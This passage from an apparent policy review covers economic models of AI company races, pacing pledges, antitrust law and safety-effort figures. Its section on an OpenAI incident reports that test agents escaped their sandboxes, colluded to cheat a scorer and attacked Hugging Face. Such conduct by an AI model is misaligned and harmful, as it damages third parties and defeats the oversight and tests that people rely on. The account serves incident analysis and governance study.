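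In the same model, giving each company more resources always brings the technology sooner, but below the critical market size it also makes the technology safer, because companies spend part of the extra resources on safety. A rule that restricts resources could therefore make the technology less safe in an industry with few competitors.

Competition can even make companies release AI systems too slowly. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each release a system now, or test it first and release it later. A release shows the market whether the system is safe. If the two systems are similar and private testing is unreliable, each company would prefer to learn from its rival's release before making its own. Fewer may then release early than would be best for the two companies together. If testing is accurate and the first company to release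 gains a large advantage, the usual race to the bottom returns. But the model assumes that an unsafe system does no more harm once the company withdraws it. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but much less so for a system that has escaped its makers' control.

### Gan's model of a three-company race

The models so far mostly show the direction of an effect, such as that more companies create more danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) attempts to estimate the size of the effects. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three companies during what he calls the takeoff period. It begins when an AI system can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field.

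Each company divides its compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. At full speed, 50% goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Total compute doubles every six months, and more capable models also speed up research, so progress accelerates. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months, and half of the capability gain comes in about the last three.

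The hazard is the rate per month at which a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's notation it is

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *Ḟ*] × *e*<sup>−*S*</sup>,

where *F* is the capability of the best model and *Ḟ* is the speed at which capability is rising. The first term in the brackets is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, which is there even if nobody trains a stronger one. The other is the danger of training stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet, and it grows with speed. *S* is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both. A year of safety research at the usual 5% adds about 1.03 to *S*, and so multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by *e*<sup>−1.03</sup>, or about 0.36.

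The probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>, where *H* is the total hazard over the whole takeoff. Gan sets this probability at 75% for a takeoff at full speed, so *H* is about 1.39. Three quarters of *H* falls in the second half of the capability scale. Slowing down lets companies reach those dangerous levels with more safety knowledge, but they also spend more months at each level, so it reduces risk only if the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure.

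A company that cuts its research does not slow down as much as one might expect. If *x* is the percentage of compute that goes to capability research, the length of the takeoff in months, *T*, satisfies

2<sup>*T*/12</sup> = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2<sup>18/12</sup> − 1).

Suppose a company halves its research share from 50% to 25%. The square root of 2 is 1.414, and 2<sup>18/12</sup> − 1 is 1.828, so the right-hand side is 1 + 1.414 × 1.828 = 3.586. Solving for *T* gives 22.1 months. Halving the research compute therefore adds only about four months. The delay is small partly because Gan assumes diminishing returns, so halving the compute cuts the pace by only 29%, and partly because the slower company has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

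### What makes the companies race

Gan compares racing with a common rule that sets one research share for all three companies, chosen to maximise their total expected payoff. Racing companies finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months with a risk of about 6%.

The difference has two causes. First, the companies compete for a commercial prize, which Gan assumes makes up half of the industry's final value. A company with a year's head start over two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, instead of a third of the time. Second, a catastrophe at any company destroys all three, but a company deciding whether to speed up counts only its own loss.

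A company weighs the safety gained from another month of delay against what the month costs it. The month costs 0.25% because money later is worth less than money now, and another 2.5% because the company becomes less likely to win the prize, for a total of 2.75%. Since the company counts only a third of the danger, it will wait only if the delay reduces the total hazard by three times that, or about 8.3 percentage points. Gan attributes 0.25 points of this to the cost of waiting, 0.50 to the ignored danger and 7.5 to the contest. Under a rule that applies to all the companies, one of them wins the prize in any case and the whole danger counts, so another month is worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by just 0.25 points, one thirty-third of what a racing company requires.

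This split attributes nearly all of the risk to the contest, partly because of the multiplication by three. A company loses only 2.5% a month in the contest, and the figure reaches 7.5% because the company ignores two thirds of the danger. The share of the risk attributed to the contest therefore depends on which cause one removes first.

If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the companies would cut research to 0.33% of compute and the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. That closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each company instead counted all the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, research would fall to 3.1% of compute and the risk to 33%. Removing the competition after that would close the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the competition closes 65% of the gap.

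Gan repeats the exercise with a risk of 25% at full speed instead of 75%. The contest then accounts for 69% of the gap if removed first, 20% if removed second, and 44% on average. The gap also shrinks, from 69 percentage points to 21. So the contest is the main cause of the extra risk only if AI is very dangerous. At 25%, the danger that companies ignore accounts for slightly more of the gap on average.

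### Restraint by one company, and more safety research by all

Gan's model can also estimate the effects of measures short of the full common rule. The table gives the results when the risk at full speed is 75%.

| Measure | Capability research, % of compute | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None: three companies race | 50 | 75% |
| One company slows to the common rule's pace | 0.06 (rivals 35) | 57% |
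| All companies put 25% of compute into safety | 75 | 54% |
| Common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7 | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06 | 6% |

When one company slows down alone, its rivals slow a little too, but the risk falls by only 27% as much as it would if the same limit bound every company. Gan's formulas imply that the company's chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1%. If it instead adopts a milder limit alone, cutting research to 10%, it achieves a similar share, 30%, of the benefit of a common rule at that level.

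Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about unilateral restraint. In their model, if one company can convincingly commit to going more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals would not react to slight restraint given the size of prize he assumes, and would speed up if the prize were smaller. The two models therefore leave it unclear whether rivals would follow a company that hopes to lead by example.

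Requiring more safety research has a surprisingly weak effect. If every company must put 25% of its compute into safety, five times the usual share, the risk falls only from 75% to 53.6%, because the companies respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of compute. If a common rule also limited their speed, the same safety share would cut the risk to 4.1%. Gan therefore expects little from the safety audits in the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed.

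But the weak effect follows in part from two assumptions. First, Gan assumes that five times as much safety compute produces only about 1.6 times as much learning, which may be too pessimistic if safety research is short of chips. Second, only the final payoff counts in the model, so companies can put 25% of their compute into safety and 75% into capability, leaving none to serve customers. Real companies need revenue from customers, so they would probably not race quite so hard.

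The row for the common rule with a limited delay is perhaps the most useful for policy. This rule extends the takeoff from 18 months to 30 and removes 28 of the 69 percentage points that an unlimited rule would remove. On these assumptions, a year of shared delay does more than great restraint by one company or a fivefold increase in everyone's safety research. Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common rule's pace if each published all its capability findings at once, because none could then get ahead. He acknowledges that real publication is slower and less complete, and would also help foreign rivals.

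### What the models cannot show

Gan's precise numbers come from assumed inputs. The 18 months and the 75% are from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and he calls them illustrative. He also assumes that racing companies put 50% of their compute into research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The contest therefore accounts for whatever part of the 50% the other causes in his model don't explain. The risk from racing would be 49% if the contest were half as strong and 81% if it were twice as strong. The size of the prize is also open to dispute. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it is not obvious the winner would gain a decisive advantage over the losers.

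The fit also fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months. A short takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so each extra month of exposure adds more risk and delay is worth less. No contest of any strength would make companies settle on 50% research. The median forecasts that Gan cites for this stretch of AI development run from 9 to 18 months, so a takeoff this short is plausible. If he instead keeps the strength of the contest fixed, companies facing a 12-month takeoff put 95% of compute into research and the risk is 79%. Companies still race too fast in the model, but the 50% figure no longer holds.

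A similar failure occurs if the risk at full speed is below about 12%. Discounting and the ignored danger then push companies past 50% research even without a contest. The median risk estimate in surveys of AI researchers is 5% to 10%, but those estimates aren't specific to a takeoff at full speed, where the risk should be higher.

Other omissions affect the model's implications for policy. Gan leaves out foreign competitors, the benefits of AI to customers, and the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the companies. Including that harm would be a reason to go even slower than the common rule. Each company also keeps to a fixed research share throughout, so it can't respond when a rival slows down, unlike the companies in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026).

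None of these models supports a halt as such. Gan's common rule is a form of pacing, although it would feel much like a halt at first, because companies would begin at about a twenty-ninth of their racing speed. Capability research would never stop, and growing compute would complete the takeoff in less than six years. A permanent halt could not be the best choice in this model, because companies receive their payoff only when the takeoff is complete. Abraham and colleagues likewise assume that one of their two countries is certain to build artificial general intelligence, and let the countries choose only how fast. Roussel and colleagues include a pause, but they compare it only with racing, so they can't say whether it is better than a speed limit.

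The models also leave out the legislature. Gan assumes a common rule that everyone obeys and asks what would follow. He shows that a voluntary version would not last, since any company could gain by speeding up again. That is good evidence that the rule has to be binding, but it does not show that governments cannot pass one while the race is on, which is what the precondition argument needs.

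## Whether AI companies can slow down without being forced to

If rival companies can restrain themselves, neither a halt nor a law has to come first. Most of the models in the previous section can't be used to test this, because the companies in them choose once and never react to each other. Real companies do react, and a company that expects its rival to speed up in response has less to gain by speeding up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when this expectation is enough to make two profit-seeking companies hold back without government involvement.

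### Two companies and a safety threshold

In their model, each company chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits occurs at a hazard rate of λ per year. In the simplest case λ is constant, and in others it grows with the distance above the threshold.

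Each unit of capability raises a company's profit by a proportion α, and each unit its rival gains lowers that profit by a smaller proportion β. If both race, profits therefore grow at α − β a year. If both pace, which here means moving along the threshold at speed *g*, profits grow more slowly, at *g*(α − β), but nothing can go wrong. A profit that grows at a rate *x* and is subject to a discount rate *r* is worth 1/(*r* − *x*) times its current level, and a constant hazard works like extra discounting. For two companies that start level on the threshold, the values are

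joint pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

joint racing: 1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β))

and pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

If α = 0.30, β = 0.20, *r* = 0.15 and *g* = 0.5, all per year, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, so joint pacing leaves both companies better off when the hazard exceeds 5% a year.

Companies may still race when the hazard is above 5%. Suppose it is 10% and one company is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader drops to the threshold's speed for a year, it avoids a 10% risk but gives up half a unit of capability, which costs it about 15% of all its later profit, so it does better to race. Constant racing stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α, which is 15% here. The 5% cutoff is lower because a year of slowing down costs a company only about 5% of its profit if its rival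 slows down too.

| Hazard per year | Value of joint pacing, in years of current profit | Value of joint racing | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 12.5 | only racing |
| 10% | 10 | 6.7 | racing or pacing |
| 20% | 10 | 4.0 | only pacing |

The middle row resembles Carlsmith's stag hunt. Both companies would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to.

Higher danger favours pacing because racing companies have more to lose. Faster safety progress favours it because the threshold then moves nearly as fast as the companies could, so they give up little growth by keeping to it. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%, so a hazard of 10% would rule out constant racing. Faster safety progress also makes a race somewhat less dangerous, which weakens the case for pacing, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that the effect on growth is at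 least as strong. This is more encouraging than Gan's result, in which companies respond to more safety research by racing harder.

### Where restraint breaks down

A company already above the threshold stays in danger while it pauses, because its existing models are still in use. In the example, with a hazard of 10%, both companies do better to keep racing if safety research would take more than about 3.2 years to catch up. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks many years are needed. Companies like those in the example would wait if Amodei were right and race if Lifland were, so voluntary restraint would fail in the more dangerous case.

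Keeping new models secret also undermines restraint. In the middle range of danger, companies keep pacing because if one races, the other will race from then on. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each new model stays secret for a fixed time before release. A company can then race unseen, and by the time its rival finds out, the lead is too large to close. Pacing can survive longer secrecy when the danger is greater. In the example, it survives up to 5.8 years of secrecy if the hazard is 10%, but only one year if it is 6%, and about ten weeks if it is 5.2%. A few months of secrecy would therefore break restraint only where the danger barely justified it.

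The example's numbers are illustrative, and the model makes cooperation easier than it would be in reality. Its two companies agree on where the threshold is and know when they have crossed it, whereas in reality there are more than two companies, some of them in China, and they have no agreed threshold. On the other hand, the companies in the model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. If they also cared about harm to others, pacing would be easier to sustain.

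### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has said since April 2025 that OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

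OpenAI's clause would probably deter nobody, even though it resembles the threat that sustains pacing in the model. In the model, renewed racing hurts the company that broke the truce, but a careless rival would suffer little if OpenAI weakened its safeguards. The clause mainly protects OpenAI's position, and it allows the least careful serious competitor to lead OpenAI to lower its standard.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that such commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promised to delay development only if it was leading the race and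 saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

The exception for a leader makes sense in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the danger depends only on the most capable company, so a pause by the one behind doesn't reduce it. But Anthropic itself decides whether it is leading and whether the risk is significant. The case against slowing down first also depends on how rivals respond, and a leader can lose little by trying. In one of the model's worked cases, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses only 1.5% of its value compared with racing from the start. That leader was only slightly ahead, though, and a company with a larger lead would have more to lose.

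Critics used the withdrawal against Anthropic when it went public in November. The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

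Amodei defends staying at the front with what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He says this works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

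Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is leading two races, one to good practices and one to superintelligence, and drawing its rivals into both. He considers its best practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks the first race doesn't make up for the second. He also worries that job applicants will praise whatever practices they think Anthropic wants to hear about. Amodei's mechanism probably works for practices that barely slow a company down, such as letting in outside evaluators, which OpenAI agreed to soon after Anthropic did. It is less likely to make rivals slow down, because they have a commercial reason not to copy a company that moves slowly.

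### Fourteen days and six weeks

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The company is exercising this restraint alone, and it would accept a wait roughly four to six times as long if a law bound its rivals too.

Häggström called the pledge "so lame I can hardly find words for it", but Lifland calls 14 days "non-negligible". He predicts that if Anthropic kept to the pledge throughout the takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He also sees some value in practising the technique before a longer wait becomes necessary.

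Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and was not responding to an incident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model suggests that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research went on, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both can be right, because a company that launches a model six weeks late may lose customers but hardly slows AI down if its researchers keep working.

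OpenAI has paused training twice after accidents, the second time in late September, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says its AI agents escaped a secure 'sandbox' again* (2026). This shows that a company can halt its own work while competing with others. But a pause to repair a failure is easier to justify to investors than one that only gives the rest of the world more time.

### Outside evaluators and the White House Accord

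Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could sustain pacing by reducing how long progress stays hidden. In September Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators whatever its rivals did. By mid-October it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays, as it explains in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

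These arrangements may not do what the model requires. To keep a rival pacing itself, an evaluator has to reveal roughly how fast the company is advancing, which is what the company is most likely to treat as confidential. An evaluator who reports only on safety practices could find serious problems without telling rivals how fast the company is moving. One solution would be for the same evaluators to work in several companies, as METR already does in two, and certify only whether each was keeping to an agreed pace.

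Evaluators also have no power to stop anything. As Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?*, evaluators can inspect and warn, but the companies that build the systems make the decisions. The paper nevertheless favours starting with voluntary steps, in which each company names the person responsible for every consequential decision and publishes how long it spends building systems and how long checking them. A company could do this alone without revealing its capabilities or slowing down. In support, the paper examines fifty older mechanisms of control, from football referees to trading halts on stock exchanges, and finds that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. That is encouraging, but a list of well-known mechanisms will contain few of the voluntary rules that failed.

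The White House Accord of September 29 applies outside checking more widely. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is supposed to monitor their capabilities and alignment, including any tendency to hack other systems. An internal team then checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee makes sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. As Mascellino reports, the accord does not settle whether these measures should eventually become law, while Trump said AI firms should police themselves.

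The Accord contains no speed limit and no penalties, and in Gan's model, audits alone leave the incentive to speed unchanged. The board committee is the only body listed in the Accord that has authority over a company's executives, and it is part of the company. The Accord could still help if the audits let companies see more of one another's progress, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the audits.

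### Why rivals cannot simply agree

The most direct solution would be for the companies to agree on a slower pace. But the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly could easily count as one.

Six days after the chief executives endorsed pacing, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions worth less, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide. As Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies on public statements, including the executives' posts of September 12 and the employees' letter of July. A court may well decide that endorsing a slower pace is different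 from agreeing to adopt one. Even so, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a slowdown with rivals.

A good motive might not protect AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on competitive bidding among engineers, which the society defended by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable, even on grounds of public safety. One of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason agencies and courts may be unable to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition.

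Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

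The request for an antitrust exemption met hostility from both parties' camps. The Trump administration's phrase "moat-digging" implies that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). From the other side of politics, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The two requests are consistent if the companies fear each other more than they fear regulators, but an exemption would also let them limit competition for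 reasons unrelated to safety.

Most of the experts in the Chamber's survey opposed a formal exemption too, and one noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Many would welcome guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. It probably leaves companies the most room to share research and testing methods, and the least to agree on a common limit on speed, which pacing requires.

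In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can pace without an agreement because each only reacts to what it sees the other do. The subscribers who are suing also accept that any company may slow down on its own. But when either racing or pacing could last, companies that are already racing need a way to switch together, and talking to each other is the simplest.

A law that sets the pace avoids this difficulty, because companies that obey it have not made an agreement with each other. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for such a law. For American companies, this reverses the order that the precondition argument proposes, because the government would probably have to act, by approving their agreement or passing its own rule, before they could safely agree to halt together.

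## What AI companies' safety work looks like under competition

AI companies that can't agree to slow down could still each put more effort into safety at their present speed. In models of AI races, competition leads them to put in less. Companies and outside evaluators published more figures on safety effort in 2026 than before, so the amount of effort is easier to check, but it is much harder to show that competition is the reason when effort is low.

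### Compute and staff

OpenAI made the best-known promise of safety effort in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team responsible had never received anything close to that share. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after creating it.

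OpenAI's promise covered only a fifth of the compute it had secured by 2023. If the company's total had doubled every year, that amount would have been just 2.5% of the total by 2026. Competition could plausibly explain the team's shortfall, since products and safety research needed the same chips. But the team may have lost influence when Sam Altman returned as chief executive, because its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had voted to remove him in November 2023.

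In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how much of the company's AI research Claude performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

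In Gan's model of a three-company race, safety gets about 9% of research compute. Anthropic's figure is lower, at about 6%. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for far more, at least a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use, though a budget covers salaries as well as chips.

Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies coordinate on pacing, so it evidently thinks competition affects them. One week's figure isn't enough to measure the effect. A low share could also have other causes, for instance if safety teams lack people and good ideas rather than chips. Gan cites the 2026 accounts of one frontier company, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. If most of that was research, safety work competes for chips mainly with capability research, where one would expect a race to hurt it.

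The figure also depends on what Anthropic counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy to define perfectly. They would count doubtful cases as capability work, because companies under a limit would have a reason to relabel their research as safety. To check the 6%, outsiders would need the category definitions and the chance to rerun Anthropic's automatic classification on a random sample, according to Park (2026) in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a detailed Korean summary of Anthropic's measurements.

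The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. But xAI faces much the same competition as Anthropic and OpenAI, which do have such teams, so competition alone can't explain the difference.

### Time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, compared with months previously. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. This is some of the most direct testimony that competition shortened safety work, but it comes from anonymous sources at one company.

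The time between models has also become short. Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 61 days later. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from a graph that the later model scored about 8 points higher on an index of AI capabilities, a gain that had previously taken roughly six months. However, a company can work on several models at once, so the interval between two models doesn't show how long either was tested.

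Intervals can also be short without competition. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR believes that much of the speedup comes from AI's help with the research (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). A company with no rivals would have the same help. Competition has more effect on whether a company spends the time it saves on longer testing or on reaching the next model sooner.

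More time would be useful because models are reaching the top of existing tests. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate the work of junior researchers. The model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding of low risk. It criticised the survey's size and framing, and the report's neglect of the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Haste may have contributed to these problems, but a careful company would also struggle to write harder tests as quickly as its models improve.

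### Safety reports and outside grades

Developers usually describe a model's safety tests in a document called a model card or system card. Several were late or missing in 2025. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a card in August. Writing a card takes little compute, so these delays suggest that launch dates took priority. But competition does not always delay reporting. In July 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and its system card on the same day, including results from 3,200 sessions in which auditors examined the model's behaviour.

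The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in July 2026, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The evidence ends on June 3, so the grades don't cover the summer or autumn.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
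| OpenAI | C+ | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D− | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D | D− | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | C− | F |
| xAI | D | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

Of the eight companies graded both times, four got a lower grade the second time, one got a higher grade and three got the same grade. The industry was weakest in existential safety, which covers preparation for losing control of AI. Reviewers called the companies' efforts in this area "entirely inadequate".

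The Future of Life Institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it has an interest in how companies are graded. The panel that grades them is independent, but its members choose their own weights, so a one-step change in a company's grade could reflect a change in the panel's judgement rather than in the company's practices. The low grades are therefore better evidence about those practices than the small changes in grade are.

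In an interview carried by Magzter, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, attributed the low grades of December 2025 to a "race to the bottom" among unregulated companies. The grades alone are not enough to test that explanation. The three companies with the highest grades are also the leading American developers. This fits models in which laggards take more risks to catch up, but it fits equally well with the simpler idea that richer companies can afford more safety staff.

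### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran many AI agents in separate environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and helped each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

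These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation by two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and took no payment from OpenAI. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026).

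The investigation could not determine whether haste contributed, because its agreed scope covered the agents' behaviour and excluded OpenAI's safeguards and procedures. The best evidence on haste is therefore OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An internal team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 did not know how significant this activity was. OpenAI fixed the immediate problem and resumed testing before it understood what the agents had been doing.

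OpenAI attributes the incident to misaligned behaviour, gaps in its safeguards and poor handling of early warnings. Resuming so soon looks hasty, and a company under less pressure might have waited, but OpenAI had no launch date to meet for the model behind most of the activity because it did not intend to release it. The tests used weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products because they were meant to find out what the models could do. Warnings also get lost between teams in organisations that have no competitors.

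To show that haste contributed, an investigator would need to know why OpenAI had not extended its monitoring to these tests, and whether anyone had proposed doing so and been refused the time, staff or compute. METR has since called for companies to log cases of AI misbehaviour and let independent investigators examine the most serious (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The proposal focuses on why the AI systems acted as they did. Investigations would also need to cover companies' schedules and budgets to establish whether haste contributed. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, so the causes are unlikely to be unique to OpenAI.

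The incident led OpenAI to increase its safety effort despite competition, once the harm was public. The company paused some training, moved staff to security and alignment, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI says this came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

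### Customers and cheaper safety research

Competition can also increase safety effort if customers prefer models they can trust. OpenAI's account contains some evidence of this. When OpenAI repeated its tests with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the rate at which models tried to break into computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold, so the company had built much better protection for its customers than for its internal tests. The safety index shows a similar pattern. Seven of the nine companies got a better grade for current harms, which customers are more likely to notice, than for existential safety. But existential safety is also a harder problem, so companies might do worse on it even if customers cared about both equally.

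Customers also want models that refuse less often. Anthropic expected Claude Opus 5's automatic filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests to intervene 85% less often than those of Claude Fable 5. That may mean fewer false alarms, more missed attacks or both, since the figure measures only how often the filters intervene. Not all customers reward restraint, either. When Anthropic announced in late November that it had delayed training its next model, one user replied that they hoped Google would crush the company, and InfoQ used the comment as the title of *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Online comments are a poor sample of customers' views, but the companies do read them.

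Safety research can grow quickly even if its share of resources does not. In Gan's model, for example, a constant share provides twice as much compute every six months. AI is also making the research cheaper. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended safety problem for a total of 800 hours. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap they were given, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents' compute cost roughly $18,000, or about $22 an hour.

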